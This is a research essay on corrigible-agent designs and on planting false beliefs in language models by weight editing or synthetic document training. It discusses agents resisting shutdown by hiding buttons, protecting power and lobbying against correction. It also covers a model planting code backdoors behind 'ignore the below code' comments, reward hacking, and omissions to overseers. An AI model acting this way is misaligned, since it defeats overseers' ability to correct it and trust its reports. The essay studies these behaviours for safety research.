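A counterfactual planner can also use a planning world that ends after a fixed number of steps. Such an agent never starts a project whose benefits come only after that point, so it avoids some of the half-finished work left by an agent that assumes its goal will last. Holtman points out that people could also exploit this shortsightedness if they ever had to fight the agent.

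### Predicting what would happen after a refusal

Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation, under which an agent can refuse updates for free but earns slightly more by accepting them, puts the separate forecast into the agent's reward. Let Q(a, refuse) be the total future reward that the original goal would bring after action a if the agent refused updates. The transformed reward is

Q(a, refuse), plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts

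The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so all the long-term planning is inside Q.

Consider again the delivery robot that makes 10 deliveries unless someone presses its shutdown button, with a 30% chance of a press and a shutdown worth 1. Hiding the button costs one delivery and cuts the chance to 1%. With δ = 0.1, the values are:

| The robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
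|---|---|---|
| leave the button and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| leave the button and accept shutdown | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| hide the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| hide the button and accept shutdown | 8.92 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot loses nothing by refusing, so hiding the button only wastes time. The transformed goal keeps the preference against hiding the button but rewards the robot slightly more for accepting than for refusing. Accepting still beats refusing by δ even if the robot's predictions are wrong, because both rewards contain the same estimate of Q. A bad estimate could still make the robot hide the button if it overvalued hiding by more than one delivery.

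The robot can accurately predict what would happen if it refused an update, so it needs no false belief about shutdown. The false assumption is in the reward, which values each action as if the robot would refuse. Q is also calculated as if the robot's later self would act on the original goal and refuse further updates, but the transformed robot will accept them.

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, one tile sometimes sent an authorized shutdown command and another sent an unauthorized one. The agent could disable either tile but was meant to disable only the unauthorized one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while the alternatives, including agents programmed always to accept authorized updates, almost never did. In the second, an agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformation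 came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given a large reward for receiving updates also did fairly well, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after supervised fruit to get the update.

The first test raises a difficulty for overseers with a back-up plan. The transformation makes an agent accept updates only through channels that the designer has defined as proper. If overseers would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, Q includes that loss of power. The agent could then gain by protecting its power supply, even though it would have accepted the update. The designer can define the proper channels broadly enough to include the power switch, but has to think of the switch in advance.

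### Disregarding how long a run will last

Thornley proposes building agents that disregard the probabilities of different trajectory lengths (how long the agent will run before shutdown). Hudson describes these agents as deciding as though nothing they do can affect how long they keep acting. The agent's world model can still contain the correct probability of each length, since the agent applies the false assumption when it weighs the lengths against each other.

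In a simple version of the idea, the designer gives each length a fixed weight. Suppose there is a 99% chance that overseers will shut the delivery robot down at noon, and otherwise it runs until evening. A nearby round brings 5 deliveries by noon and 10 by evening. A trip to a distant depot brings none by noon and 20 by evening. At the true probabilities, the expected number of deliveries is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05 for the round and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for the trip. If the robot instead weighs noon and evening equally, it values the round at 7.5 deliveries and the trip at 10, so it chooses the trip, which has a 99% chance of delivering nothing.

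This is an instance of Hudson's objection that outcomes in very unlikely cases can dominate the agent's choice, which may greatly reduce performance or even make the agent resist correction. Thorstad's 2026 criticism, that such agents treat a probability as fixed when their own actions change it, concerns the same weights. Neither objection depends on the agent having inaccurate beliefs.

### Ranking obedience above the task

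Nayebi's (2025) design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* doesn't rely on any false assumption about shutdown. The agent has five separate objectives, in order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It weights and sums them, and Nayebi spaces the weights, α₁ to α₅, far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on the safety objectives.

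In the basic model, the agent can act immediately and disable its off switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow the action or switch the agent off. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective, and the other choices score −1. The agent uses its own beliefs to calculate how much its action changes the probability that the off switch works. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent with these weights always waits, and its plan leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged.

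The goal-stability assumption removes the incentive to resist by lowering the probability the agent assigns to a correction. Nayebi leaves that probability at its true value. He limits the agent's possible loss by bounding the task reward, and makes the penalty for resisting larger than anything the agent could gain from it. The agent can therefore include in its plans what will happen if the human switches it off.

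The safety objectives protect only against what their definitions cover. Soares and colleagues saw the same weakness in penalties for deception. The truthfulness objective, for example, applies to every statement the agent makes but doesn't require it to volunteer information. A robot that foresees a refusal could therefore mention its punctual deliveries and leave out the wet parcels. A robot that assumed its goals would not change would have no motive to hide the wet parcels from its overseers, although it might not mention them either.

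### Forecasts on request

A robot with an accurate world model can still give an inaccurate answer. In the earlier forecasting example, a robot with Soares and colleagues' correction term answers 0 when the true chance that people press the button is 0.3, even though it loses reward in proportion to the squared error of its forecast. In Holtman's planning world, people still press the button 30% of the time, so a robot that plans in that world does best by answering 0.3.

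The same robot gives wrong answers to questions that depend on what a press does. If it delivers 50 parcels a day, and a press would stop it all next week, its overseers should expect a daily average of 0.7 × 50 = 35. The robot answers 50 because it keeps working after the press in its planning world. Hudson's transformed agent would make a similar mistake. Its reward is calculated as if it refuses updates, so it can mispredict what follows an update even when it correctly predicts whether one will arrive.

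L predicts the environment but not the robot's stop mode, which is part of the robot's own program, so overseers who bypassed the planning rule and read L directly would still lack part of the forecast. Holtman describes how a second learning system could predict the agent's behaviour from the recorded observations, since each one also shows what the agent did. Together, the two predictions would give the right forecast for next week. Holtman never uses the second prediction to build a planning world, so overseers could have it without giving the planner a reason to resist.

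In the simple version of Thornley's proposal, the robot would give a worse answer. If it gives equal weight to being shut down at noon and working until evening, it minimizes its expected penalty by stating a 0.5 chance of shutdown, even when the chance in its world model is 0.99. Nayebi's agent has no planning assumption that would distort its answer. However, his truthfulness objective applies to statements about the present state and the agent's observations, so a designer would have to extend it to cover forecasts.

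Everitt and colleagues describe two agents, each with a drawback. The agent that considers time-inconsistency has to predict future reward functions, as overseers want, but it uses those predictions to protect its present goal. The agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no incentive to protect its goal, but its designer may never have given it the predictions.

### Learning, successors and self-modification

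Holtman's separation can survive learning because the agent builds a new planning world at every step, from the latest L and without a stop mode. This depends on how the button works. In his design, the button makes the agent's program stop issuing commands, so L gets no evidence that commands fail after a press. If the button cut power to the robot's motors instead, the robot could learn that its commands have no effect after a press. The planning world, built from L, would then include the shutdown, and the agent would again have a reason to prevent a press.

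Learning can also give an agent a reason to protect its world model. Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose reward depends on what they believe about the world. Such an agent might represent 90% confidence in one state over another as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes this into account may try to prevent changes to its world model. An agent that ignores this possibility has no such incentive, so overseers can keep improving the model's predictions.

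Nayebi proves a result for repeated rounds that allows for errors in the learned objectives, but its conditions are very hard to meet. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts reward that comes one round later, and M the weighted total that bounds its reward in any round. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One margin can't be larger than α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while M is more than 4α₄ because the three higher objectives have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. An agent that planned even a few rounds ahead would not meet this condition. Over ten rounds, the bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the errors by more than 400 million.

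Successors are a problem for separate planning. Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that an agent that disregards what happens after its stop button is pressed has little reason to put stop functions in the machines it builds. In Holtman's car factory, the 10,000 penalty makes the agent give a second petrol line a stop function, but not a line that builds only petrol engines, because the rewards after the press depend on the number of finished cars.

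Hudson also lets successors refuse updates. Updating a successor requires approval from it and every agent before it in the chain. The first agent can therefore block an update to any successor, so it has no reason to build successors that resist updates, and the bonus again leads it to accept them. It also receives a penalty for building any agent that doesn't follow the scheme. The designer has to specify which actions count as building an agent, and a large penalty gives the agent more reason to look for a loophole in that definition.

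Nayebi has each new agent inherit the five objectives unchanged. That doesn't help if an attacker rewrites them, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether a modified agent will ever break the rules. This is because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish, and no program can do that. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

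An agent may also modify itself to remove the separation between the two models. Hudson reduces the incentive to do this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it acts. By the time the agent could alter its beliefs or its goal, it would already have received that reward. Holtman's factory agent has some reason to keep its correction, because a version without it would divert production to lobbying. In his simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. It refused four cars but accepted six, and the altered agent then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. Holtman cautions that a very large penalty would lead the agent to devote extensive resources to protection against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It would also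 let an attacker extort two cars with a barely credible threat to alter the function.

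## What happens when language models are given false beliefs

If an agent has separate models for prediction and planning, its designer can put the goal-stability assumption in a specific component. A language model, a neural network that produces text, has no separate component for the assumption, because the same weights store what it has learned about its developer, baking and itself, and also produce its plans. A designer can state the assumption in the model's instructions, or train the model until it behaves as if the assumption were true, but only experiments can show which other beliefs change as a result. Researchers have run such experiments with false claims about football, cakes, gravity and code review.

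### Changing one fact at a time

Early work used knowledge editing, which changes what a trained model answers about one subject, usually through a small calculated adjustment to its weights. For example, an edit might make the model answer that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. A person who learned of the transfer would also update their beliefs about which league Messi plays in and which country he lives in. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and tests whether edited models make them.

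The test contains 2,000 edits that add a recent fact and 2,000 that replace a fact with a false one. Half of the false edits are about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions about facts at most two steps away. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince among the brother's siblings. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also change its answer about the siblings of the label's founder. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

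Across three editing methods and four models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits nearly always carried over when the subject was called by another name, but the models often missed the edits' logical consequences. With the ROME method, GPT-J correctly answered 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them. A developer that writes a lot about its own models would be more like a popular subject.

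In samples of 200 failures, models kept their old answer in at most 32% of cases. In the rest, they declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. So a model edited to assume that its goals will not change might become unreliable about its overseers, neither drawing the right conclusions from that assumption nor keeping its accurate beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. The models could evidently infer many consequences of a fact in the prompt, even when they missed the consequences of the same fact after an edit to their weights.

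### Training on invented documents

A later method also changes the weights, but by training the model on text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post from the AI company Anthropic. They start with a "universe context", a long description of a world where the false claim is true, and summarize it as a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, generates ideas for particular documents, then writes and revises them. They train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, such as news reports and textbook pages, as though they were ordinary text from the web.

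Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim, loosely, if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Two of their tests are multiple-choice and a third asks open questions. The hardest test shows the model both the true and the false account and asks it to reason about which is more likely. Most of the experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. It adopted many false claims, including invented news such as a twelve-nation contest to host the 2034 football World Cup, when in fact Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. But scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

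One model learned from its training documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the inverse-cube law when solving a physics problem, but picked the inverse-square law when shown both side by side. Its beliefs were fragmented in the way Lewis described his own.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents falsely claiming that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They also instructed it to hide backdoors (secret ways for an attacker to get in) in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes relied on the claim and added such comments, which could have led a reviewer straight to the backdoor. Yet its belief score on the hardest test was close to zero, meaning that the model recognized the claim as false when comparing it with the true account.

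This shows that a false belief about overseers can affect a model's conduct even if the model drops the belief when asked about it directly. The documents may not have been needed, because putting the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect. The model was also following an order to deceive, and the belief didn't serve any goal of the model's own.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

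In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models believe the false facts they are given or only repeat them. They measured the depth of a belief by whether the model uses it in tasks where it matters only indirectly, whether it survives scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents things it learned normally. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Some were events after the model's training data ended, and others were conceivable but false earlier events, subtle technical errors, or obvious falsehoods.

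The study compared three methods of giving a model false beliefs. The first was a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), chosen as the most convincing of 20. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent method of editing a model's weights. The third was training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

To test indirect use, the researchers asked models that had been taught to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The prompted model and the model trained on documents both used the false temperature in such tasks, while the model edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The false law of gravity also affected estimates of how likely astronomers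 are to find planets around other stars.

Slocum and colleagues told each model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. But the document-trained models were much worse at holding on to obviously false facts.

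Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training gives models no reason to question deeply held beliefs, and note that later training might. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, also held the beliefs as strongly as smaller ones or more strongly. This counts against the expectation that a more capable model will recognize that a belief about its goals is false, though Wang and colleagues caution that more advanced models might recover the truth through introspection or a better understanding of the world.

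For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to label a statement true or false. Ordinary probes labelled most of the implanted facts true and the facts they replaced false, whether the facts were implanted by prompt or by documents. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on examples that included other implanted facts, both true and false, and tested it on one it hadn't seen. It identified most of the false ones, but missed all of the invented events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before.

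A probe may detect a difference even when the model believes the implanted statement. The stricter probe seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than web pages do. But the same quirk could reveal that a belief was implanted. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one.

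### What decides how far a belief spreads

Designers of an agent that assumes its goals will last would want the assumption to affect only its motives. The method that implants beliefs most deeply makes this harder, because its universe context supplies background, reasons and implications along with the claim. It does so partly because a claim alone leaves its consequences open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the Earth's year might have a different length, or something else might keep the length the same, and the documents have to specify which.

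Documents claiming that a model's goals will never change also have to explain why, and any reason they give is a prediction about the overseers. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with the universe context mattered much more than how realistic the documents looked, so a designer can't easily leave the explanation vague and still expect the model to adopt the belief.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying how many different prompts they used to generate them. Greater variety hardly changed models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how much they used the fact in indirect reasoning. This suggests that training on many rewordings of one text could limit the fact's spread into such reasoning. The model might then say its goals will last but not plan accordingly, in which case the assumption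 wouldn't remove its motive to resist.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test how training on a false claim affects related beliefs. One test is whether training a model on the claim that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 also makes it more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the control beliefs were more stable, but the related beliefs didn't always shift. Both results are a problem for a designer who wants to train an agent to assume that its goals will not change. The assumption would probably affect unrelated beliefs in the smaller model, and its reach would be hard to predict in the larger one.

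The effect seems to weaken, but not disappear, on topics further from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift shrank as questions became less similar in meaning to the training data, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

### Pretending and believing

The document experiments also bear on whether a language model can act on an assumption without believing it, as an agent with effective disbelief does. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the obviously false facts. The models could point out the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but they learned the contents anyway.

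Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true, but this model stopped stating the facts as true when they removed the instruction. Another model, which they told to pretend but did not train, did well on open and multiple-choice questions but badly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with training. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents for each fact, with the fact shown in a marked block of the prompt, so that the prompt controls what the model believes. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model drops the belief when someone challenges it over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact resist such challenges better.

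A belief that a designer can switch on and off would suit an agent that needs to plan on one assumption and forecast on another. But it lacks the compensation that makes adjusted payoffs work. A language model that only pretends its goals will last still has something to gain by dropping the pretence if retraining would set those goals back. The pretence matters most when engineers arrive to retrain the model.

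### Beliefs that later training tests

Overseers change a model's goals by training it, so an implanted belief that its goals will not change has to persist through the training that changes them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied how an implanted belief affects later training, using the case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task. Models that learn to do this can also misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling a model during the training that such exploits are acceptable prevents the unrelated misbehavior, and they wanted to know whether documents added before that training could prevent it too.

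The documents appeared to work, since models described reward hacking favourably and approved more of their own exploits. But the models still became broadly misaligned when they learned to exploit flawed tasks. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scales they tested, documents can steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an old one.

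By this standard, a model could pass every test for believing that its goals are stable and still respond to retraining in a way we wouldn't expect from that belief. A designer who checked only the model's statements about its future would miss this.

### A claim that the world contradicts

Researchers have also used synthetic documents to give models background knowledge about their own training, according to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). Researchers have observed that models change their behaviour after learning that their developers plan to retrain them, so beliefs about future goals affect behaviour. But none of the experiments described here gave a model the belief that its own goals will stay the same.

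How well that belief would hold probably depends on how it is worded. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most of their tests, the probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained around 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. "No developer ever changes a model's goals" contradicts much of what a model can read. For example, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers train models on documents about their Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models with identical later training can end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked the Claude 4 models for misalignment while it was still training them, and found several problems.

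A model that reads both posts learns that its developer looks for faults during training, finds them, and has ways to change a model's values. These facts closely match the delivery robot's three steps: a fault, an attempt and a success. A narrower claim, such as "your developer decided last month to leave your goals as they are", doesn't contradict any of them. It resembles the invented recent events, which models came to believe so fully that the stricter probe didn't distinguish them from real knowledge.

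A designer who implants the belief could therefore fail in two ways. If the narrow claim takes hold, it is likely to spread to related beliefs. The model would then expect its developer to be satisfied, and that expectation would affect its forecasts, its requests and its reports on its own work. If the sweeping claim stays isolated, the model may repeat it in ordinary conversation but abandon it when it sees contrary evidence. An agent with access to company files or the web will eventually find such evidence. Wang and colleagues expect that a model in regular contact with outside information might gradually correct its false beliefs, but they had not thoroughly tested this.

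Implanting the belief also makes honest communication with models harder. Wang and colleagues warn that models may trust people less if they come to expect people to routinely tamper with their beliefs. They recommend telling a widely deployed model that it has been trained to hold false beliefs, though not necessarily which ones. If the implanted belief is that the model's goals will not change, this disclosure would strongly hint that the belief is false. The disclosure would also make it harder for overseers to truthfully reassure a model that they have no plans to change it.

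### An experiment that would test the assumption

Existing methods are enough to test the goal-stability assumption directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model on invented facts about the model's own outputs, so its settings are usable here. It starts from 11 key facts and uses 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and 1 to 10 documents per idea, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The model trains on the resulting documents once.

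Researchers could prepare three sets of documents stating that the model's goals will last. In the first, the reason would be that the developer is happy with the model, and in the second, that the weights are on a chip no one can rewrite. The third would give as little reason as possible. A fourth set would describe the same developer without mentioning the model's goals, to show what effect the training has without that claim.

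They would then tell each trained model that its developer will review it this week, and give it a record of past reviews and revisions with the same frequencies as in the delivery robot's case. The model's answers would show what the belief had done to its other predictions:

| The model's probability that | The belief stays isolated | The belief spreads as evidence would | The belief acts as an intervention |
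|---|---|---|---|
| its goal will change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the review will find a fault | 0.60 | 0.186 | 0.60 |
| the developer will attempt a revision | 0.56 | 0.060 | 0.56 |
| an attempt would succeed | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A real model's numbers would be noisier, but the patterns are different enough to tell apart. The satisfied-developer documents should lower the second row even in a model that draws few inferences, because they state the conclusion outright. The chip documents should lower the last row most. Asking the same questions about another company's model would serve as a control. If those answers change too, the belief has spread beyond the model's own case, as it did to the control beliefs in the 3-billion-parameter model.

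A model's stated probabilities aren't enough to show what it believes, since the model that wrote "ignore" comments acted on a claim it rejected when questioned. So the researchers would also set tasks in which the belief should change what the model does. The model would write handover notes, choose between a long project and a short one, or decide whether to give new software a working stop function. For comparison, models that are given the claim only in their prompt, or are told to pretend to believe it, would do the same tasks.

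Finally, the researchers would reveal evidence of retraining in stages, from a critical review to a notice that the engineers have started. At each stage they would repeat the questions, give the model time to reason, and offer it a way to delay the engineers. The model given the fourth set of documents, which does not have the belief, would serve as the baseline. If the other models try to delay the engineers less often than the baseline at first, but just as often once the notice arrives, then the belief removed the motive to resist only until retraining began.
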